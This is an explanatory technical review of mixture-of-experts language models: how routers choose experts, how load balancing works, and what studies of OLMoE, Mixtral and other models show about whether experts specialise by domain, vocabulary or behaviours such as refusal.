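# Do experts in mixture-of-experts language models specialise in behaviours, or only in domains and vocabulary?

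## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts language model has, in most of its layers, a set of small networks called experts, only a few of which run for any given piece of text. Researchers long described these experts by the subjects and words they receive. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, first circulated in 2025, that "experts encode more than domain or lexical features". The question is whether some experts specialise in behaviours, such as refusing a request or keeping to a supplied document, or whether subject matter and vocabulary account for what they do.

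The mechanics bear on the answer, because the way a model picks its experts limits what an expert can come to specialise in.

### From one feed-forward network to many

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a hidden state, which is a vector (a list of numbers), often a few thousand long. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them in two steps. The first step, attention, computes a vector for each token from the hidden states of that token and the tokens before it, so that "bank" in a sentence about rivers and "bank" in a sentence about loans end up with different hidden states. The second step, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately. The layer adds the result of each step to the hidden state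 instead of overwriting it.

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each layer has one feed-forward network, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with several smaller ones, called experts, which share the same structure but have different parameters (the numbers that training sets). The rest of the layer is unchanged. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirms numerically, in two models of the Granite family, that the experts' combined output is simply added to the hidden state, as it would be in a dense model.

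An expert in the model described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix reduces the hidden state from 2,688 numbers to 1,856, and the second expands it back to 2,688. The two matrices have about 10 million parameters in total. Each of 23 layers has 128 such experts, plus a larger one that always runs. The experts hold 29.8 billion of the model's 31.7 billion parameters, but each token uses only 1.84 billion of the experts' parameters, about 6%.

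This saving is the reason for the design, which lets the model store a great deal while keeping the computation for each token small. The drawbacks are mostly practical. All the experts must be held in memory even though few of them run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that such models are harder to serve to users than dense ones.

Developers do not give each expert a subject, despite what the name suggests. Training adjusts all the experts and the mechanism that picks them at the same time, chiefly to improve the prediction of the next token. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* that each expert can specialise in a domain, a linguistic pattern or a modality (text or images, for example). The design allows this specialisation but does not guarantee it, so only measurement can establish what a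 given expert responds to.

### The router

The router is the part that picks. It is a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the layer's $E$ experts. For a token with hidden state $h$ it computes a score for every expert and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$z = Wh, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{z_j}}$$

The layer then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, a rule known as top-k routing, and runs only those. If $T$ is the set of chosen experts, the output of the layer is a weighted sum:

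$$\text{Output} = \sum_{i \in T} \tilde{p}_i \, \text{Expert}_i(h), \qquad \tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}$$

The second formula rescales the weights of the chosen experts so that they sum to one.

Suppose a toy layer has four experts, $k = 2$, and the hidden state $h = (1.0, -0.5, 2.0)$. Each expert's score is the dot product of its row with $h$. Expert 1's row is $(0.5, 1.0, 0.5)$, so its score is $0.5 \times 1.0 + 1.0 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times 2.0 = 1.0$.

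| Expert | Row of W | Score | Probability | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.224 | 0.269 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.609 | 0.731 |
| 3 | (−1.0, 2.0, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.030 | does not run |
| 4 | (0.5, 2.0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.136 | does not run |

Experts 2 and 1 have the highest probabilities, so they run. Suppose expert 1 returns (2, 0, −1) for this token and expert 2 returns (0, 1, 1). The output is 0.269 × (2, 0, −1) + 0.731 × (0, 1, 1) = (0.538, 0.731, 0.462), and the layer adds this vector to the hidden state.

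Models differ in the last step. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose equation uses the original probabilities without rescaling. With those weights, the toy output would be (0.448, 0.609, 0.385), which points in the same direction as the rescaled one but is about a sixth shorter.

If the second number of the hidden state changes from −0.5 to 0.1 and the others stay the same, the four scores become 1.6, 2.0, 0.2 and 1.7, and the router picks experts 2 and 4. Expert 4, which previously had no part in the output, now has a weight of 0.43. Expert 1 drops out even though its score rose, because expert 4's score rose more. The router runs only the highest-ranked experts, so an expert can drop out of a text because other experts' scores changed. A record of only which experts ran also omits the weights, so an expert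 with a weight of 0.27 counts as much as one with 0.73.

The router's only input is the hidden state $h$. Information about the topic of the text, or about whether a request is harmful, is available to the router only if earlier computation has encoded it in $h$. Any property that shifts $h$ in a direction that affects the router's scores can change the choice of experts, including the identity of the token, the subject of the document and the harmfulness of the request. The equations therefore allow an expert to be associated with a behaviour, but they also allow that association to arise only because the router responds to a property of the text that happens to accompany the behaviour.

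The model repeats the choice for every token at every layer. Each layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 5 in one layer and expert 5 in the next have only their number in common. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI (anyone can download its parameters), picks 4 of 128 experts at each layer, from about 10.7 million possible sets. Across all layers, a token passes through 144 of 4,608 experts, according to Fayyaz and colleagues.

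Routing makes it harder to compare a model's activations on two texts. In a dense model, the same neurons process both texts, so a researcher can subtract one set of activations from the other. In a mixture-of-experts model, the texts may go to different experts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* notes that when they do, a neuron-by-neuron difference inside the feed-forward step is undefined. The researcher can still compare the layer's outputs or which experts ran.

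### Shared experts

Some models add one or more experts that bypass the router and run for every token. The usual reason is that much of what a feed-forward network does, such as handling ordinary grammar, is useful for nearly all text, and without these shared experts, several others may each learn it separately. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language survey, identifies this duplication as a weakness of models with a few large experts, where the router can only combine coarse blocks of knowledge.

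*LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) offers two ratios that show how much of the computation is shared. Let $n_e$ be the number of experts the router can pick from, $n_a$ the number it picks, and $n_s$ the size of the shared expert, measured in units of one ordinary expert. The share of all expert capacity that runs for a token is

$$A = \frac{n_a + n_s}{n_e + n_s}$$

and the part of this that is the same for every token is $S = n_s/(n_a + n_s)$. In the model with 128 experts described above, the router picks six and the shared expert is twice the ordinary width, so $A = 8/130$, or 6.2%, and $S = 2/8$. A quarter of the expert computation is identical in kind for a poem, a proof and a refusal.

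Counting how often each expert runs cannot reveal behaviours in shared experts, because they always run. A shared expert could in principle do much of the computation behind a model's refusals, and the counts would not show it. The benefit of shared experts is disputed. Muennighoff and colleagues found them ineffective in their experiments and left them out of OLMoE, which makes that model simpler to study in this respect.

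### Load balancing

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that starts slightly better gets more tokens, improves faster and attracts still more, while the others barely train. Researchers call this expert collapse. It wastes parameters, and it also slows computation, because developers usually spread experts over many processors and a popular expert becomes a bottleneck.

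The common remedy is a penalty during training. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Return to the layer with four experts and count $f_i$ as a share of all the choices made. If every expert gets a quarter of the choices and an average probability of 0.25, the sum is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. If two experts take everything, with average probabilities of 0.48 each, the sum is 2 × 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.48. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the probabilities of overused experts.

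OLMoE gives this penalty a weight of 0.01. It also has a second penalty, the router z-loss, with a weight of 0.001, which keeps the router's scores from growing too large. Only the first governs how evenly the model uses its experts. Some schemes guarantee balance outright. In Expert Choice, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens from a batch, instead of each token taking a fixed number of experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* explains that such schemes did not displace top-k routing because a model that writes one token at a time has no batch of future tokens to distribute.

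Load balancing discourages experts from serving a single subject, as OLMoE's training data illustrates. The model picks 8 of 64 experts per layer, so under perfectly even use each expert would process 12.5% of all tokens. Web pages made up 95% of the data, the main collection of program code about 2.5%, and the two collections of scientific papers together about 1.9%. An expert that processed only code would get roughly a fifth of its even share, and the balancing penalty would push the router to send it other text as well. An expert reserved for refusals would presumably fall even further below its share, since refusals are rarer than code in almost any corpus. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that enforced balance may degrade specialisation.

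The pressure to use experts evenly still allows some specialisation. A weight of 0.01 is light, and an expert can run more often than its even share on one subject if it runs less often on others. The effect also depends on the set of tokens over which developers require balance. An expert could hardly favour one kind of document if every document had to use all experts evenly, but it may run constantly in one document and rarely in the next if developers require balance only across a large and varied batch. The developers of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, balance over the whole batch and, as Fayyaz and colleagues report, credit this with more diverse experts.

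We should therefore expect an expert to run more often on some kinds of token than on others. An expert that runs on 20% of tokens of one kind and 12% of another would be ordinary, while one that runs only when the model refuses would be strange.

### The models studied

Most of the evidence on behaviours comes from six open-weight models. The last column gives the share of tokens each expert would process if all experts were used equally, which is the baseline for judging whether an expert runs unusually often.

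| Model | Developer | Experts per layer | Used per token | Even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Microsoft | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE | Allen Institute for AI | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |

What counts as an "expert" varies across the models in this table. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, and its router chooses among 28 possible pairs of experts at each layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, and its router chooses among about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. Because each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B is a small part of what runs, it can specialise more narrowly, and removing it should have less effect.

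Developers have moved steadily towards many small experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 per layer in DeepSeek-V3, which balances its load without the kind of penalty described above, and 384 in Kimi K2. By late 2026 the largest open-weight models were much larger than the six in the table. Mistral describes its Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, as an open-weight mixture-of-experts model but does not state how many experts it has. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts it at about a trillion parameters, with 52 billion active at a time. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 896 experts per layer, with 16 picked per token and 2 shared. All but one of its 93 layers have experts, so the model has more than 82,000 routed experts, compared with 4,608 in GPT-OSS-120B. Findings about a layer of 8 or 128 experts may not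 apply to a layer of 896.

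## Domain, vocabulary and the settling of routing during training

Before anyone looked for behaviours in experts, researchers counted which kinds of text and words each expert received. Muennighoff and colleagues defined these counts precisely in their analysis of OLMoE. The model suits such work because its developers released both the training data and the checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points in training.

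### Three measures

Domain specialisation is the share of a domain's tokens that an expert processes:

$$\text{Domain specialisation}(E_i, D) = \frac{N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$, and $N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those tokens for which expert $E_i$ is among the $k$ highest-scoring experts. The value is informative only when compared with the even share, which is 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral. An expert specialises in a domain to the extent that its value there differs from its usual share.

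Vocabulary specialisation replaces the domain with a single entry $x$ in the model's vocabulary:

$$\text{Vocabulary specialisation}(E_i, x) = \frac{N^{(k)}_{x,E_i}}{N_x}$$

It is the proportion of all occurrences of $x$ that go to expert $E_i$. The token $x$ can be either the current input token or the next token, and the two versions give different results.

Suppose we pass 100 tokens of code and 400 tokens of web text through a layer with four experts, two of which run for each token. The word "return" occurs 30 times in these 500 tokens.

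| Expert | Code (100 tokens) | Web text (400 tokens) | "return" (30 occurrences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 (80%) | 180 (45%) | 27 (90%) |
| 2 | 60 (60%) | 190 (47.5%) | 15 (50%) |
| 3 | 50 (50%) | 210 (52.5%) | 12 (40%) |
| 4 | 10 (10%) | 220 (55%) | 6 (20%) |

The percentages in the first two columns of counts are domain specialisations, those in the last column are vocabulary specialisations, and the even share is 50%. Expert 1 has high values for code and for "return", but it processed 180 tokens of web text and only 80 of code, so code makes up 31% of the tokens it processed. An expert can have a high value for a domain and still process mostly other text, because the formula divides by the number of tokens in the domain, not the number the expert processed. Similarly, an expert that ran on 80% of the tokens in refusals could still process mostly other text.

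The table also doesn't show whether expert 1 runs on "return" because the word is common in code, or runs on code because code is full of words like "return". To find out, we would compare how often it runs for the same word in code and in web text. Suppose 20 of the 30 occurrences are in code and 10 are in web text. If expert 1 runs for 18 of the 20 in code and 9 of the 10 in web text, the word alone accounts for the choice. If it runs for all 20 in code but only 7 of the 10 in web text, the context also affects the choice.

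The third measure, router saturation, concerns time. It compares the experts that run at an intermediate checkpoint $t$ with those that run at the final checkpoint $T$, on the same texts:

$$\text{Router saturation}(t) = \frac{m_1(t) + m_2(t) + \dots + m_N(t)}{kN}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $m_i(t)$ is the number of experts that the router picks for token $i$ both at checkpoint $t$ and at the end of training. Three tokens in the toy layer are enough to show the calculation.

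| Token | Experts at the checkpoint | Experts at the end | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return" | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 100% |
| "the" | 1, 3 | 3, 4 | 50% |
| "salt" | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 50% |

The average is 67%. Two random selections of two experts from four would agree by half on average, so 67% is only a third of the way from chance to full agreement. Chance agreement is much lower in OLMoE, which has 64 experts. It is 12.5% for the full set of eight selected experts, and 1.6% if we compare only the highest-scoring expert for each token ($k = 1$).

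### What OLMoE's experts receive

Muennighoff and colleagues measured domain specialisation in the first, middle and last layers of OLMoE (0, 7 and 15). Many experts run far more or far less often than chance on particular domains. The most extreme is an expert in layer 0 that processes nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers. That is about eight times what it would process if tokens were spread evenly across experts. In layer 7, scientific papers and GitHub code often go to the same experts. On C4, a broad crawl of the web, the experts run about equally often. We would expect the balancing penalty to act most strongly there, since web pages made up nearly all of the training data.

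The vocabulary counts show what some of these experts have in common. For layer 7, the team counted only the highest-scoring expert for each token in a sample of web text, leaving out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times. One expert received 91% of the occurrences of "brother" and 78% of "daughter". Another received 98% of "Jesus", 90% of "God" and 80% of "Quran". A third received every occurrence of "Sunday" and "Christmas". Two more handled connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore", and ran together unusually often. One of these two received 46% of "So", which is a strong preference, since an even split would give each expert 1.6%.

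Vocabulary may explain many of the domain results. In layer 7, the expert for family words is among the three most active on books, where such words are common. An expert that receives units and measurements, such as "GHz", runs often on scientific papers and seldom on books. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that domain and vocabulary specialisation are closely linked, because domains differ in their words. An expert's word list may also reflect a kind of document. The list for another expert in layer 7 includes "pills", "pharmacy", "login", "password" and "Essay", which have little meaning in common but tend to appear together on spam pages.

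Experts specialise more by vocabulary in later layers, where their specialisation follows the token the model is about to predict more closely than the token it has just read. This makes refusals harder to study, because they tend to open with a few stock phrases. An expert in a late layer could run in most refusals simply because the next word is "sorry".

### What Mixtral's experts receive

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for specialisation by subject in their own model and found hardly any. They passed documents from The Pile, a public collection of texts from many sources, through the model and recorded which experts the router chose in layers 0, 15 and 31. In all three layers, each expert's share of tokens was very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a collection of synthetic exercises,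 had a slightly different distribution, most visibly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the exercises being synthetic and using a narrow range of language, so this apparent subject preference may also reflect vocabulary.

They did find signs of sorting by syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did "Question" in English text, and the tokens that indent code always did. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on subjects because it comes from a few passages in which the team coloured each token by its first-choice expert, not from a count over a whole collection.

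Their counts cover only neighbouring tokens. The table gives the range over eight collections of text, and the chance levels are those expected if the router picks experts at random.

| Layer | Same first-choice expert for two consecutive tokens | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| 15 | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| 31 | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 46% |

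The second chance level is high because two random pairs drawn from eight experts have only about a 54% chance (6/8 × 5/7) of not overlapping. In the first layer, repeats are close to chance, probably because the hidden state there still consists mostly of the token itself, and neighbouring tokens are usually different. By layer 15, the hidden states of neighbouring tokens also carry information about their shared context, and the same first choice recurs about twice as often as expected by chance. Repeats are about as frequent in philosophy papers as in code, so subject matter does not explain this increase. Because neighbouring tokens are not independent, treating 10,000 tokens from 50 refusals as 10,000 separate observations greatly overstates the certainty of a result.

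### Why the two models differ

Muennighoff and colleagues applied their own measures to Mixtral and confirmed the developers' account. In the layers they examined, every expert received close to its even share of 25% of the tokens in every domain, and vocabulary specialisation was weaker than in OLMoE. The two papers therefore disagree because they studied different models, not because they used different methods.

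Their explanation is upcycling, in which developers copy the feed-forward network of a finished dense model several times and continue training with the copies as experts. The experts start out identical, and training may never make them very different. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same explanation. The paper compares Mixtral with DeepSeek-MoE and its own OpenMoE model, both trained from scratch, and finds that particular tokens go to particular experts in those two models but not in Mixtral. It is uncertain whether Mixtral was upcycled. Both teams infer that it started from the dense model Mistral-7B, and Xue and colleagues, who rely on a social media post for this, call it probable.

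Even if the premise is true, upcycling is only one of several differences between Mixtral and OLMoE. Mixtral has 8 large experts per layer, and OLMoE has 64 small ones. A Mixtral expert can receive at most four times its even share of tokens, and an OLMoE expert at most eight times. Because Mixtral has so few experts, each one must also handle a wide range of text, which could hide a preference for biology.

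OpenMoE helps a little to separate these explanations. Its developers trained it from scratch, with 32 experts per layer, 2 of which run for each token. In the layer that Xue and colleagues examined, most experts showed no preference for a domain, although one slightly favoured code and another books. But individual tokens went to the same few experts almost regardless of context. "Have", "has" and "had" shared one expert, and "can", "will" and "would" shared another. The expert that favoured code also received "=" and line breaks. Training from scratch therefore seems to be associated with sorting by vocabulary, but does not by itself produce experts with a strong subject preference. A proper test would train two models that differ only in whether they start from a dense model, and compare how their experts specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues compared the two ways of training, but they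 report the effect on performance rather than on specialisation.

Xue and colleagues concluded that routing depends on the token and little on context. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) has since narrowed that claim to the first layers. Routing shows a clearer pattern for natural languages than for subjects, and this pattern also varies with depth. Bandarkar and colleagues found in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) that language-specific experts are concentrated in the early and late layers, while languages tend to share experts in the middle layers.

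### When routing settles

In OLMoE, most routing choices settle early. In the most settled layers, about 60% of choices already matched those of the finished model after 1% of pretraining (about 20 billion tokens), and about 80% matched after 40%. Later layers generally settled sooner than earlier ones, and layer 0 was much slower than the rest. The choice of highest-scoring expert settled more slowly than the set of eight selected experts.

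At 80% saturation, an average of 6.4 of the 8 experts chosen for a token are the final ones. Even in the layers that had settled most, between one and two experts per token still changed during the remaining 60% of pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that a router at 100% saturation may still adjust the weights that set how much each chosen expert contributes to the output.

In *FLAME-MoE*, Kang, Yu and Xiong (2025) repeated the measurement on a new set of fully open models. Their largest has 10.3 billion parameters, and 8 of its 64 experts per layer run for each token. Most layers passed 70% saturation by the midpoint of training, after a steep rise in the first few thousand steps, and deeper layers again tended to settle sooner. Unlike in OLMoE, agreement was higher for the top-scoring experts than for the full set. The two results are not exactly comparable, because 2 of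 the 8 active experts in FLAME-MoE are shared ones that run for every token. If they were counted, they would match at every checkpoint and raise the figure for the full set.

A larger difference is the length of training. The biggest FLAME-MoE model trained on 23 billion tokens, only slightly more than OLMoE had processed at its 1% mark. Saturation is measured against each model's own last checkpoint, where it is 100% by definition. In both models it rises quickly and then more slowly, but the results therefore do not identify a number of tokens after which routing stops changing.

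Kang and colleagues also found that vocabulary specialisation increased during training. For each expert, they took the two tokens with the highest specialisation at the end of training and traced those tokens' scores back through earlier checkpoints. This method is likely to exaggerate the rise, because it selects tokens whose final scores happen to be high. The increase is still plausible, and it appeared in most of the experts they plotted.

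Before either of these studies, Xue and colleagues had reported that routing settles early. They followed the tokens "ed" and "an" through successive checkpoints of OpenMoE and found almost no change in which experts received them. The routing stayed stable even though the developers cut the proportion of code in the training data from about 52% to 20% partway through and switched to a different training objective. They suggest that an expert becomes good at the tokens it usually receives. Sending one of those tokens to an expert that has never processed it makes the prediction worse, and training then pushes the router back to the old choice.

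We can't infer what the experts specialise in from these results on timing. Suppose a router assigned every word in the vocabulary to experts at random before training and never changed the assignment. Its saturation would be 100% from the first step, but its experts would not correspond to subjects, grammar or behaviours. Similarly, a router that separated true statements from false ones could have the same saturation curve as one that separated nouns from verbs.

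### Does early settling rule out refusal experts?

Language models learn to refuse mainly after pretraining, through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and preference tuning on pairs of answers, one better than the other. This late timing does not by itself show that refusal has no experts of its own. Even if the router has already settled how it distributes tokens by then, an expert that runs more often in refusals may be responding to something other than their words or subject.

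OLMoE provides some support for this inference. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones, from 59.7 to 84.1, but hardly changed the distribution of work among the experts. Muennighoff and colleagues tracked that distribution with the unweighted load-balancing penalty, which went from 12.22 to 12.16 on the fine-tuning data and from 9.09 to 9.13 on web text. They did not train on this penalty during fine-tuning, so it could not have kept the distribution steady.

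A different measure gives similar evidence. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked the experts in each layer by the size of their contribution to the layer's output, before and after supervised fine-tuning. The median correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.989 for OLMoE and 0.915 for Instella, another fully open family of models. Preference tuning changed the order even less.

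These figures make it unlikely that fine-tuning reassigns experts wholesale. They are much weaker evidence against the possibility that a few experts come to run more often when the model refuses. The penalty depends on totals and averages for each expert, so two experts could exchange many of their tokens without changing it. The penalty was not entirely stable either, rising from 13.85 to 14.85 on program code. Zhou and colleagues' rankings come from texts grouped by domain, not by whether the model refuses.

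Saturation has the same limitation, because it is an average over tokens, and for OLMoE those tokens came from ordinary web pages. If refusals made up one token in a thousand and fine-tuning rerouted every one of them, saturation would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The inference also fails because stable choices do not imply a fixed rule. The router computes its scores from the hidden state, which fine-tuning can change by altering the attention steps and experts of earlier layers. In the toy layer of the previous section, changing one number in the hidden state changed which experts were chosen, although the router's matrix stayed the same. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to recognise harmful requests may well shift their hidden states in this way, and can leave those of a recipe or a news report almost unchanged. The router would then send harmful requests to different experts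 than before, even if its parameters had been frozen since early in pretraining.

A new behaviour might not need new routing. Fine-tuning also adjusts the experts' parameters, so an expert that already runs on harmful requests could learn part of the computation that produces a refusal. Zhou and colleagues show that an expert's internal workings can change while its share of the tokens does not. They found 240 intervals in OLMoE's pretraining during which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the ranking of individual neurons by importance changed noticeably. On fresh text, 209 of these intervals met both conditions again. In fine-tuning, the neuron ranking changed less than in these intervals, but still more than the ranking of whole experts.

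Pretraining may also explain why some experts run more often when a model refuses. Web text contains many passages about weapons, fraud and poisons, and many in which people decline requests. Some experts could already run more often on such passages before the model is trained to refuse. Fine-tuning might then teach the model to refuse without changing this routing, which had settled long before. These experts would appear linked to refusal in the finished model, but the link would predate the behaviour, and subject matter would describe them better. To distinguish this case from one in which fine-tuning changed the routing, researchers would have to pass the same requests through the model before and after post-training and compare which experts run.

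## Finer accounts of what experts respond to

Counting how often each expert is used for a subject or a word would not detect an expert that responds to the end of a formula or the start of an explanation. A subject such as "scientific papers" is too broad, and a count for a single word ignores the sentence around it. In 2026 several research groups proposed finer descriptions. They disagree about whether an expert has one narrow task or many unrelated ones, and about whether individual experts are the right unit to describe.

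### Experts with one narrow task

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts perform narrow tasks. Their clearest example is an expert in the last layer of OLMoE that closes brackets in LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use to write formulas. "Mathematics" would be a poor description of this expert, because it mainly raises the probability of "}" and similar tokens.

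They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, write a label for each of hundreds of experts. They passed two million tokens of The Pile through the model under study in passages of 32 tokens. At each token, they measured how much an expert changed the hidden state as the router's weight for the expert times the length of the vector the expert returned. For each expert, Gemini received 20 of the 40 passages with the largest changes, along with the words the expert made more likely, and wrote one sentence about the expert's role. In a separate step, Gemini received ten more of the 40 passages, mixed with ten from other experts in the same layer, and judged which ones fitted the label.

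Herbst and colleagues scored these judgements with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of accepted passages that were correct with the proportion of correct passages that the judge accepted. Most labels scored above 0.8. The labels covered every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They include chemical suffixes such as "-ine", patent citations, the rules of role-playing games, and the provinces and districts of Iran.

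Gemini labelled an expert in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B as responding to philosophical, legal and logical propositions, but the label failed, scoring only 0.30. After rereading the passages, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert responds to general truths, hypothetical cases and causal explanations, whatever the topic. If they are right, it responds to a way of reasoning more than to a subject or a word, which has some bearing on whether experts specialise in behaviours. However, they reached this interpretation after the test and did not score it.

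Herbst and colleagues also tested the labels of 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences, 20 for each expert. Each sentence had a token at which the expert should run and a word that it should promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, an expert for idioms should run on the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word in its layer, but nearly any expert that runs would be, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token. On sentences written for other experts, the expert ran in 20% of cases, compared with 12.5% for an expert picked at random. The labels therefore help to predict when an expert runs. The test is weaker evidence about what the expert does, because the researchers calculated each expert's contribution but did not remove the expert to see what changed.

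### Routing and functional specialisation

An expert can receive many kinds of tokens and still do the same thing with all of them. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure routing specialisation, which concerns the tokens that the router sends to an expert, separately from functional specialisation, which concerns the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely.

For both, they sort the model's vocabulary into groups of similar tokens. Let $P$ be the expert's distribution over these groups and $Q$ the average distribution for all experts in the layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are:

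$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no group in common.

The score depends on the number of groups. Suppose that closing brackets make up 10% of the tokens that a layer's experts promote, other symbols 40% and words 50%. One expert promotes closing brackets half the time and words the other half. If we use only two groups, symbols and words, the expert and the layer both have a 50–50 distribution, so the score is 0. If we give closing brackets their own group, the score is 0.305.

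Herbst and colleagues repeated the measurement on a million tokens with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 groups, and subtracted the score random sampling alone would produce. The table gives some results for the bracket expert and an expert in layer 9 of OLMoE that handles fragments of Asian and African names.

| Groups | Brackets: routing | Brackets: functional | Names: routing | Names: functional |
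|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.112 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.294 | 0.186 | 0.091 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives an ordinary mixture of tokens but promotes a very narrow set. The names expert does the reverse. Across OLMoE, functional specialisation rises steeply in the late layers and is highest with 5,000 groups. Herbst and colleagues conclude from this that late experts perform fine-grained tasks rather than cover broad subjects.

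We should discount that conclusion somewhat, because splitting a group into smaller ones can raise this divergence but never lower it. Scores should therefore rise with the number of groups for almost any expert. (The table can still show a small fall because the 5,000 groups are not exact subdivisions of the 1,000.) The size of the rise is still informative, and the bracket expert's score rises sevenfold.

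The routing scores are low. Even the names expert, which has one of the highest in the model, scores less than 0.2 out of a possible 1. The scores are low partly because the groups consist of tokens without their context. The expert for role-playing games mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into" in passages about games, and its routing score never exceeds 0.102. An expert that received ordinary words, but only while the model was refusing a request, would also have a low routing score.

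### Many unrelated features in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, observe that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must serve several. They argue that the categories an expert serves are unrelated, rather than related as anatomy and diseases are, and call this the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis.

They give two reasons to expect it. First, categories that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference. Second, load balancing pushes the router to spread similar tokens over many experts if developers balance over batches that cover few subjects. The second reason seems weak for OLMoE, whose batches hold about four million tokens, unless its developers balanced over smaller parts of a batch.

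Lasy and colleagues find the categories using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as injuries or electronic components. The dictionaries had 32,768 features for OLMoE and 131,072 for GPT-OSS-20B, with between 32 and 128 active for each token.

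The next step is to find the features that lead the router to pick a given expert. For expert $i$ with score $z_i$, let $\tau_i$ be the $k$-th highest score among the other experts, which is the threshold that expert $i$ has to beat. The margin $m_i$ and the estimated contribution $c_{if}$ of feature $f$ to it are

$$m_i = z_i - \tau_i, \qquad c_{if} = a_f \, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

where $a_f$ is the strength of the feature, $d_f$ is its direction, and $\nabla m_i$ gives the change in the margin for a small change in the hidden state. In the toy layer of the first section, expert 1 had a score of 1.0 and the second-highest score among the others was 0.5, so its margin was 0.5. If a feature contributed 0.7 to that margin, the router would drop expert 1 without it. Lasy and colleagues rank features by how much larger their positive contributions are on tokens that the expert receives than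 on other tokens, and assign each feature to at most one expert.

They then took the top 20 features of each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent subject, its features should all fall into one cluster. An expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B. Twenty features placed at random in 50 equal clusters would fall into about 16.6 on average.

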